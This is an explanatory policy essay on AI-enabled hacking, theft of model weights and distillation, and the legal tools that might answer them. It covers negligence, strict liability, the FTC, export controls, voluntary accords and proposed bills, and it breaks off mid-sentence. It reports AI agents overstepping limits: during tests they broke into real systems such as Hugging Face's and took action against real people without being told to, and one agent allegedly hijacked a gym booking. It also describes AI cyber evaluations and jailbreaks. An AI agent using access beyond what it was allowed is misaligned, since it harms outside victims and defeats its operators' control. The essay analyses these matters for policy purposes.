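# AI-enabled hacking and the theft of AI models: do they need regulation?

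## The threats and the legal tools that could answer them

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to do much of the work of breaking into a computer system. Attackers have always used software, but until recently a person had to direct it at each step. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, can now carry out a break-in from start to finish. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), have become targets too, because a copy of such a model would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service.

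At a hearing in the US House of Representatives on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies. Republicans replied that regulators were not making enough use of existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

### How a break-in proceeds

Most network break-ins go through the same stages. The intruder looks for a weakness, such as a program nobody has updated or a leaked password, and uses it to enter one machine. That machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder spreads to others (known as lateral movement), gaining wider permissions on the way. Finally, the intruder carries out the goal of the attack, usually copying data out or locking it and demanding a ransom.

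In tests, AI agents can do all of this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such network, which takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that human experts would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. But the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

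Much of that reservation stopped applying in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models took over a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The testers had switched off the safeguards that make a model refuse such work, so a member of the public would first need a way around them, known as a jailbreak.

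Other tests have produced similar but less dramatic results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found in June that agents could complete a "non-trivial fraction" of its tasks, including exploiting real flaws in web software and moving through networks built to resemble a company's.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% used AI to write malware and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. Most of these users, then, were using AI to prepare an attack and doing the rest in other ways. The figures cover only users whom one company caught, and they stop just before Mythos Preview appeared. There were already exceptions, such as the espionage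 campaign that hackers ran through Claude in 2025. The security company Irregular concluded from that campaign, in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools could do much of the work of an attack.

### Three different threats

The most familiar threat is a person who uses AI to break into computer systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, has seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers rely on cheap open-weight models, which anyone may download and run outside the developer's control, or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This fits the general assessment in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026)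 that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but makes them faster and lets them work at greater scale.

An uninstructed intrusion is a break-in that an AI agent carries out without any person telling it to. Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) recounts how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that its own agents "took sustained action against real people" beyond the remit of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time.

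When AI technology is stolen, the AI company is the victim, and the thief may want any of several things. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards without leaving a record with the developer. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind a model. They are held in code, documents and people's memories, so an employee who changes jobs can take some of them along without touching a computer. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It copies some of the original's abilities and requires no break-in, only enough access to the product to collect the answers. Protecting the weights therefore does not prevent distillation or the loss of algorithmic insights.

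### Ciaran Martin's two questions

In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Ciaran Martin (2026), the first head of the NCSC, separates two questions that he thinks people often conflate in public debate. The first is how malicious hackers can use the new AI capabilities, and whether defenders can cope. The second is what threat arises when developers lose control over their agents' actions.

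The difference between a hostile hacker and an AI agent matters for law because it affects who could have prevented the harm. A hostile hacker adapts to whatever defenders do; in Ciaran Martin's phrase, "the enemy has a vote". An agent can do this only if people let it, and those people can monitor it and switch it off. Martin therefore makes legal accountability central to the question about agents, and he wants frontier developers to propose a workable version of it. His August essay, *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, compared agents with badly behaved small children, whose parents are held responsible in most countries for the damage they do. By that comparison, whoever owns an agent should answer for what it does.

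Later reports challenge his estimates of the two dangers to different degrees. In September he called the evidence of damaging criminal use "incredibly thin", but two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise in such use. On the runaway agents, he argued in August that the harm was negligible, arguably zero, because all the incidents came from artificial tests and nobody suffered. AISI's later phrase about real people is in tension with that claim, though it does not establish lasting damage. The distinction between the two dangers does not depend on either estimate, and American lawmakers now draw it too. A bipartisan group in the House formed a caucus on AI safety in November, and its announcement listed "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems" as separate dangers (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

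One incident can raise both questions. A criminal might aim an AI agent at one company, and the agent might go on to attack ten others. Ciaran Martin would still hold the criminal responsible for all the attacks. He points out that Western governments blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack of 2017, even though it probably spread far beyond what North Korea intended. Model theft is harder to place in his scheme. It bears mainly on the question about hackers, because a stolen model could give them abilities that its developer meant to withhold.

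### The legal tools

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which courts enforce afterwards through a lawsuit or a prosecution. It can prevent harm only by making companies careful for fear of having to pay. Criminal liability under the main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), requires intent to enter a computer without authorisation, as Johnson explains. Civil claims can rest on carelessness instead. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, warned companies that existing laws may apply to them if they deploy or oversee risky agents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants to go further with a law that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

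Advance regulation imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as testing, reporting or licensing. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress to make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, report serious incidents and admit independent evaluators. A company that skipped the test would break such a law even if nobody ever misused its model.

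Security standards set out how well an AI company must protect its models' weights and the test environments from which agents have escaped. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights on a scale from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the most capable states. If a legislature made such a standard compulsory, it would be another form of advance regulation. It belongs in a separate category from pre-release testing because it concerns what leaves the company by theft or accident, not what customers could do with the product.

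Export controls require a government licence to transfer a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments have long applied them to weapons and computer chips. In June 2026 the US government applied them to two of Anthropic's models.

CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* describes that order as sudden and says it was unclear why officials had drawn the line where they did, or whether they would move it again. Critics call this kind of response ad hoc because officials decide what to do about each incident or alarming report after it happens, and companies cannot read the rule beforehand. Courts also impose liability after the event, but it is not ad hoc in this sense because they apply a rule that existed when the company made its choices. The first judge to decide what "reasonable care" means for an AI agent will still have to make up part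 of that rule. Improvising has some merit. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked at the December hearing what good a regulation would do if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. He meant this as a warning against hasty legislation, but it also helps explain why an administration in a hurry acts case by case.

### Whom each tool acts on

A break-in can involve four parties: the attacker, the developer of the AI model, the maker of the software the attacker entered through, and the victim. The legal tools affect some of these parties more than others.

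| Tool | Attacker | AI developer | Maker of the breached software | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Prosecution for an intended break-in; civil suits | Suits over careless design or supervision; criminal liability if Congress adds it | Suits over defective software, which licence terms usually try to exclude | Can sue others; may face suits from people whose data it lost |
| Advance regulation | No direct effect | Testing before release, incident reports, outside evaluation | Possible duties to find and fix flaws | Possible duty to report the breach |
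| Security standards for AI companies | Make it harder to steal a model | Must guard weights, know-how and test environments | No direct effect | No direct effect, unless the victim is an AI company |
| Export controls | Deny foreign attackers lawful access to a model | Needs a licence before serving foreign users | No direct effect | A foreign victim may lose a model it used for defence |

Harrow Billing, an invented firm of forty people in Ohio, keeps patient records for dentists. It exchanges files through a program with a serious flaw, and it has not installed the fix that the program's maker published nine days ago. A man in another country directs an AI agent to break into firms that use the program. By morning the agent has entered Harrow's network and copied 300,000 patient records.

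The man bears the most liability because he intended the break-in, but he may never face it if his government refuses to extradite him. Patients can sue Harrow over the missing update, and the software maker will point to its licence terms and to the fix. The AI developer's liability is harder to decide. If the man jailbroke a model that an American company sells as an online service, a court can examine that company's safeguards and its records of his account. If he downloaded an open-weight model, the developer no longer controlled it and may be beyond the court's reach.

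Advance regulation would have acted months earlier. A test before release might have led the developer to strengthen its safeguards, though again only if the law covered that developer. Requiring Harrow to report the attack would have come too late to help Harrow, but it might have allowed the authorities to warn the next firm. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the House hearing that such reporting has gaps while a 2022 act on it awaits implementation (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). An export control would have kept the man from buying access lawfully, unless he disguised his identity. Security standards for AI companies would have made no difference to Harrow unless the man had been running a stolen copy of a frontier model, in which case better protection at the developer might have prevented the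 attack.

Suppose instead that an AI company set its own agent to attack a practice network, and the agent got into Harrow's real one. Nobody intended the entry, so the CFAA offers no obvious defendant, and the outcome depends almost entirely on what the law expects of the developer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, urges Congress to use existing law and points to the people behind such agents. "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives," he told the hearing. A sandbox is a sealed test environment. According to Johnson's account, Chilson added that the law can require these people to take reasonable care.

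### The views and what divides them

There are six broad views on regulation. Some people, like Chilson, think existing law and AI companies' voluntary commitments are enough. Others, like Hawley, want new liability for developers, or, like Plummer, want developers to have duties before harm occurs. A fourth group would start with mandatory security at AI companies, and a fifth with export controls to keep the strongest models from adversaries. A sixth would leave the models alone and help defenders instead, so that firms like Harrow install the fix in time.

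People who hold these views share many of the same worries and disagree largely about facts. They disagree about how much AI has changed break-ins. If attackers are mainly exploiting old weaknesses faster, better defence may achieve more than limits on models. They also disagree about what thieves have taken from AI companies and how, which matters because a rule about model weights would not stop a departing employee from taking other secrets. It is also unsettled whether courts can hold anyone responsible when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. Finally, every proposal to restrict leading models has to account for the models close behind them. CyberScoop cites an AISI estimate that open-source and foreign models are four to seven months behind the American frontier, and Congress may take longer than that to pass a bill.

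## The case that existing law and voluntary commitments are enough

Neil Chilson thinks existing laws can deal with runaway AI agents. He was once chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. At the House hearing on 2 December, he said the Hugging Face break-in and others like it "trace back to human decisions". Johnson reports that Chilson and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, both blame the break-ins partly on AI companies that deliberately lowered their technical guardrails during tests. On this account, the incidents were something like laboratory accidents, and courts have long experience with people who handle dangerous things carelessly.

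Representative Eric Burlison said that fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers are already illegal. Before Congress writes more laws, he said, "I'd like to know where our existing laws are inadequate." A thief who uses an AI agent to empty bank accounts commits the same crimes as one who does it by hand. Burlison did ask for stronger federal privacy protections at the same hearing, White notes. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, suggested that private organisations may need to lead the work on safeguards. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, has called for new AI rules, which puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call.

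Democrats at the hearing agreed that people were responsible. Maxwell Frost of Florida, whom Johnson quotes, said that a company with holes in its own security cannot excuse itself by calling its models "too strong or unpredictable to control", which is close to Chilson's point. The two sides disagree about whether existing law gives those people enough reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

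### Would a new rule arrive too late?

Burlison's estimate that a regulation takes two or three years has some support in the House's record. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that new technology and an "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's AI task force, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force had published them less than two years earlier, in December 2024. The 2022 act on reporting cyber incidents has already taken longer than Burlison's estimate and is still not in operation.

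That second example also weakens Burlison's conclusion. Nicholas Leiserson still wants the act to take effect, because without it the government learns of private-sector break-ins only piecemeal. A duty to report break-ins is as useful when an AI agent carries them out as when a person does. That duty may therefore last longer than rules tied to a particular technology, which go out of date quickly.

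The argument from delay is stronger when it rests on negligence law, which covers harm caused by carelessness. Courts compare what a company did with what a reasonably careful company would have done at the time, so the standard can change with the technology without new legislation. A test environment that was secure enough for the agents of 2024 might be plainly inadequate for those of late 2026. But courts usually rule only after the harm has happened, and a contested lawsuit can itself last two or three years.

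### Anti-hacking law

The main federal anti-hacking statute, the CFAA, covers criminals who direct an agent at a victim, but its intent requirement makes it a poor fit when nobody told the agent to break in. State laws offer another route. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group is seeking a court order, not money, to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

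Duball adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defense. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators the next day that existing laws may offer some ways to bring such claims. The lawsuit gives Chilson's side a practical example, since the group could sue without waiting for Congress, and it will help his side more if the court accepts the group's argument.

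### Negligence and its cost-benefit test

A person who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. In the invented case of Harrow Billing, an AI company's agent crossed from a practice network into the small Ohio firm's real one. Harrow would first have to show that the AI company owed it a duty of care, which is easier when a company's activity creates a foreseeable risk to outsiders. It would then have to show that the company breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have. For causation, it would have to prove that proper care would have prevented the break-in and that the harm was not too remote a result. Finally, it would need to show damage of a kind that courts compensate. This could be an obstacle in hacking cases, because many American courts refuse to compensate strangers for financial loss without injury or property damage.

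Judges sometimes decide the question of breach by comparing costs. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, put the comparison into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with no attendant aboard. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

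Suppose the AI company could have sealed off its practice network for $2 million, cutting the chance of a $500 million loss from 1.5% to 0.5%. That reduction of one percentage point would have lowered the expected loss by $5 million (0.01 × $500 million). This exceeds the $2 million cost, so a company that skipped the precaution was careless by Hand's test. The precaution would have been worth buying for any reduction greater than 0.4 percentage points.

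Supporters of existing law like this approach because the company, which knows its own systems best, can do the calculation itself, and no official has to draw up a list of safeguards. But P is hard to estimate, because nobody has decades of records on how often agents leave test networks, like those insurers have for house fires. If the company honestly believed that sealing the network would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving would be $500,000, and it would not spend the $2 million. A jury might later disagree, but only after a break-in.

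The test also sets how careful a company should be, which may differ from how careful it has a financial reason to be. In the example, skipping the precaution adds $5 million to the expected harm. If the company expects a court to make it pay for only one in three such harms, its own expected cost is about $1.7 million, so skipping the $2 million precaution is cheaper. The precaution pays for itself only if the company expects to be held liable at least two times in five. The odds could easily be lower than that, because victims may never learn whose agent broke in or may be unable to afford a lawsuit. Much of the disagreement over existing law is about these odds, and there are too few cases so far to estimate them.

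The companies do take the possibility of lawsuits seriously. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it was unclear which laws would apply. Chilson could cite the word "significant" as a sign that the fear of lawsuits is already working. His opponents could reply that a company doesn't know which precautions to take if it can't predict what a court will require.

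A New York Times report of 29 September also supports both sides. According to Basu's summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This fits Chilson's claim about human decisions well, and in a negligence case the warnings would help to prove that the harm was foreseeable. But the threat of a lawsuit already existed when the executives received the warnings, and it did not stop them from brushing the warnings aside.

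### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company deceives its customers if it misleads reasonable people about something that affects their choices, for example by advertising security that it does not provide. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This unfairness test resembles Hand's test, but the words "likely to cause" allow the FTC to act before anyone suffers a loss, and no victim has to bring the case.

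The FTC has already applied this general language to poor computer security. Hackers broke into the systems of the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009, and the agency said more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges followed. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, although Congress had written the law decades before hotels used computers. People who trust existing law expect courts to apply it to AI agents in the same way.

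White reports that Chilson regards Section 5 as the main enforcement tool and wants the FTC to keep overseeing AI developers' cybersecurity. Chilson also said that if regulators find that current law "gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms", the agency could define a duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks from frontier AI. This concedes quite a lot, because such a duty would apply before any harm occurred, as Morgan Plummer's proposals would, though the agency could create it under an existing statute without new legislation from Congress.

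It might not come any faster, however, because making rules under Section 5 usually takes years. Acting case by case is quicker, but the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later disobeys. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical-testing company, because the order required reasonable data security without specifying what the company had to do. An order that required an AI developer to reduce grave risks without specifying how could fail for the same reason. Section 5 also protects consumers in particular, so it fits the leak of dental patients' records from Harrow better than a break-in where the intruder took only another firm's test data.

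### Trade-secret and economic-espionage law

American law also covers the theft of AI technology. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a federal crime to steal a trade secret. The maximum prison sentence is ten years if the thief meant to profit commercially and fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also allows the owner to sue in federal court for damages and for an order barring the thief from using the secret.

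A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. The weights of a closed model easily fit that definition, as do algorithmic insights that the company has kept confidential. An employee who leaves for a rival may still use general skills and experience. The reasonable-measures requirement also gives companies a reason to invest in security, since a company that guarded its weights poorly might lose its claim against the thief.

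Distillation is a harder case because the 2016 act permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. A company that distils a model works from answers it received as a customer. The developer can argue that the company used fake accounts or broke the terms of service, but that claim is less certain than one against somebody who copied the weights.

Even where the law clearly applies, a foreign intelligence officer working from abroad is unlikely to stand trial. Trade-secret law also compensates only the owner. If criminals used a stolen model to break into hospitals, the developer could sue the thief for its own losses, but the hospitals would get nothing under these statutes. A developer deciding how much to spend on guarding its weights therefore has much more reason to consider the damage to its own business than the damage to others. For model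 theft, this seems to me a more serious gap than any missing criminal offence.

### The executive order of June 2026

The White House has added voluntary arrangements to these laws. In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. According to Legis1, a service that follows Congress, the order also gave officials 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central point for sharing information.

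In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration kept the framework's contents private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). This secrecy undermines one of the main attractions of relying on existing law, which is that anyone can read it.

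The system may also not be entirely voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes it as licensing in practice, partly because the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A company that knows officials can do this may not feel free to refuse them early access. Some Democrats would prefer an explicit obligation. Legis1 reports that Representative Seth Magaziner raised the possibility of a law making the vetting framework mandatory and asked which part of the government should run it.

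### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a second voluntary agreement. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), while the signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

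The text fits on one page. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
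2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and that they accepted it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

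Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that the companies should do this work themselves because the models are very complex and outsiders would find it hard to "get into" them. He is partly right, since the developers employ many of the people who understand the models best. But the companies promised in the same document to bring in outside auditors, which would be pointless if outsiders could not judge the controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a commercial argument: "Safety is how trust is earned." A company whose agents keep breaking into other firms should eventually lose customers.

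Supporters differ over how much the accord settles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu reads as a claim that nothing more is needed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

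The obvious objection to the accord is that it has no penalty and no enforcer. A company that ignored all four layers would break no new rule. Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, and none of the layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Many Americans seem to share his distrust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The newspaper also notes that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in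 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that they received a favour in return, but it hurts the president's credibility as the person who holds the companies to their word.

Trump replied that the accord is "morally binding" and that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse the models. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies would do more later. These replies do not fully answer the objection. Prosecutors can pursue a criminal who misuses a model, but a developer that neglects its audits has committed no crime, and moral pressure works only if somebody outside the company learns of the neglect.

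A stronger reply is that existing law may give voluntary commitments some legal force, which is a reason to consider the two together. A company that publicly promises independent audits and then skips them may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC could then act under Section 5. In a negligence case, the victim's lawyers could cite the accord as evidence of what the leading companies considered reasonable care, and could ask the court to order the company to hand over its auditors' reports. But a judge might find the promises too vague, or decide that customers never relied on them. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case, and Duball points out that Trump left it off his list of agencies.

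## The case for new liability for AI developers

The Trump administration also wants AI companies to pay for the harm their models cause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks favour holding developers financially responsible and argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October Trump's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and to remedy "any and all harm". People who want new liability share this aim but doubt that any current statute clearly supports this warning.

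Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives a small example from Australia, where a man wanted a place in a full fitness class. His AI agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took another customer's place, though neither he nor the developer had asked it to break in.

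Paul Ohm told senators in September that the reports on OpenAI's agents "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were changed to "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The comparison also matters in civil law, where an employer generally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. No such rule automatically covers software. Josh Hawley prefers to compare agents with manufactured goods. According to Roll Call, he said that if a recklessly made product shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

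### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, even if they took every reasonable precaution. The victim must still prove who caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In 1868, the House of Lords decided the best-known early case, in which an English mill owner's reservoir had flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply the rule to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities.

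The AI company in the earlier example could seal its practice network for $2 million, cutting the chance of a $500 million loss from 1.5% to 0.5%. Under negligence law, a company that does this has met its duty and owes nothing if an agent gets out anyway. Strict liability would shift the remaining $2.5 million of expected harm (0.005 × $500 million) from outsiders to the company.

Strict liability gives the company a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to demand. Suppose one of its engineers finds a further safeguard that costs $1 million and cuts the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. The safeguard would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so a strictly liable company would buy it. A company under negligence law would buy it only if it expected a judge to learn of the safeguard and find the company careless for not using it.

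Strict liability also affects whether the company runs the test. If the test is worth $4 million to the company, then under negligence law it makes $2 million after paying for the seal. Under strict liability, it must also cover the remaining $2.5 million of expected harm, so it would lose $500,000 and cancel the test. That is the right decision for society because the test's total costs exceed its benefit.

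Supporters also argue that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes this a central argument. It summarises a model bill by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the difficulty is real but need not defeat a claim. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. A court could perhaps reason the same way about a test agent found in a stranger's network. Inferring fault would be harder if a criminal had jailbroken a commercial model, because even good safeguards sometimes fail.

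Congress would probably have to act to make AI makers strictly liable. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. He adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

AI's usefulness is also a reason for caution about changing the rule. A model that can find a way into a network can help the network's owner close it. The developer earns only its fees from that help, but under strict liability it would pay for all the damage when someone misuses the model. It might then withhold a model that prevents more harm than it causes. This concern is weaker when a model breaks into a system without being told to during a developer's own tests, because the developer chose to run the tests and controlled the conditions, while the victim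 had no part in them.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, but reports conflict on whether they have introduced it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that day that they had. Hawley's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, used the word "announced", and a day later *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described plans to introduce the bill. The release is the better authority, so the senators had probably not filed the bill by then.

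The Chinese-language summary *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) lists three main provisions of the bill, all of which would amend the CFAA. The bill's wording may differ from this translated account.

1. The operator of an agent is criminally and civilly liable if it knows that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
2. A developer is criminally and civilly liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knows, or should know, that its agent is capable of hacking.
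3. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general may bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire in hacking offences under the CFAA.

The provision on developers would change the law most. "Reasonable" and "should know" are terms from negligence law, so a developer could commit a federal hacking offence without intending any break-in. American law already makes negligence a crime in a few areas, such as water pollution. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so the provision would not impose strict liability.

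Hawley's earlier announcement referred to "reckless design", according to Roll Call. Recklessness is harder to prove because it means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless. A company that tested its agent, found that it could hack and released it without safeguards would be reckless, but one that never ran the test might be only careless and escape liability. A recklessness standard could therefore give developers a reason not to test, which a "should know" standard removes.

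Few frontier developers could now deny knowing what their agents can do. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, was less sure that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

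The role of state officials could matter as much as the standard of fault. The Justice Department answers to a president who has praised the industry's "self-policing", while state attorneys general are independent of him. Axios reports that more than a dozen of them have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in.

### Ohm's proposals and other bills in Congress

The CFAA already lets some victims sue a hacker for their losses. It does not allow suits over negligent design of software or hardware, as InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) points out. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested Congress amend the act so that consumers could sue the developers and deployers of an agent that carries out a cyberattack. For this to help against a careless developer, Congress would also have to change the exclusion for negligent design.

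Ohm would reserve strict liability for serious physical injury or death caused by an AI-related cyber incident, and would apply it to deployers as well as developers. If an agent disabled a hospital's systems and a patient died, the family would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. That rule would not help the owners of Harrow Billing, which lost 300,000 patient records. They might use the private right to sue, if Congress wrote it to include businesses as well as consumers.

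Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft "CLAIM Act" on 7 October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are people who never bought or used the product, which includes most victims of a hack.

Hawley had already introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Democratic Senator Dick Durbin in 2025. It would create a federal right to bring product liability claims over AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposed the bill as a setback for American AI and the economy. The bill's section headings, reproduced on congress.wiki,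 show that it covers harm to businesses as well as consumers. They also show that it would require foreign AI providers to register, which could give American plaintiffs somebody in the country to sue.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute published its model bill in July 2026 for legislators to adopt. It would apply strict liability only to catastrophes, which it defines as any of the following, either in one event or over twelve months:

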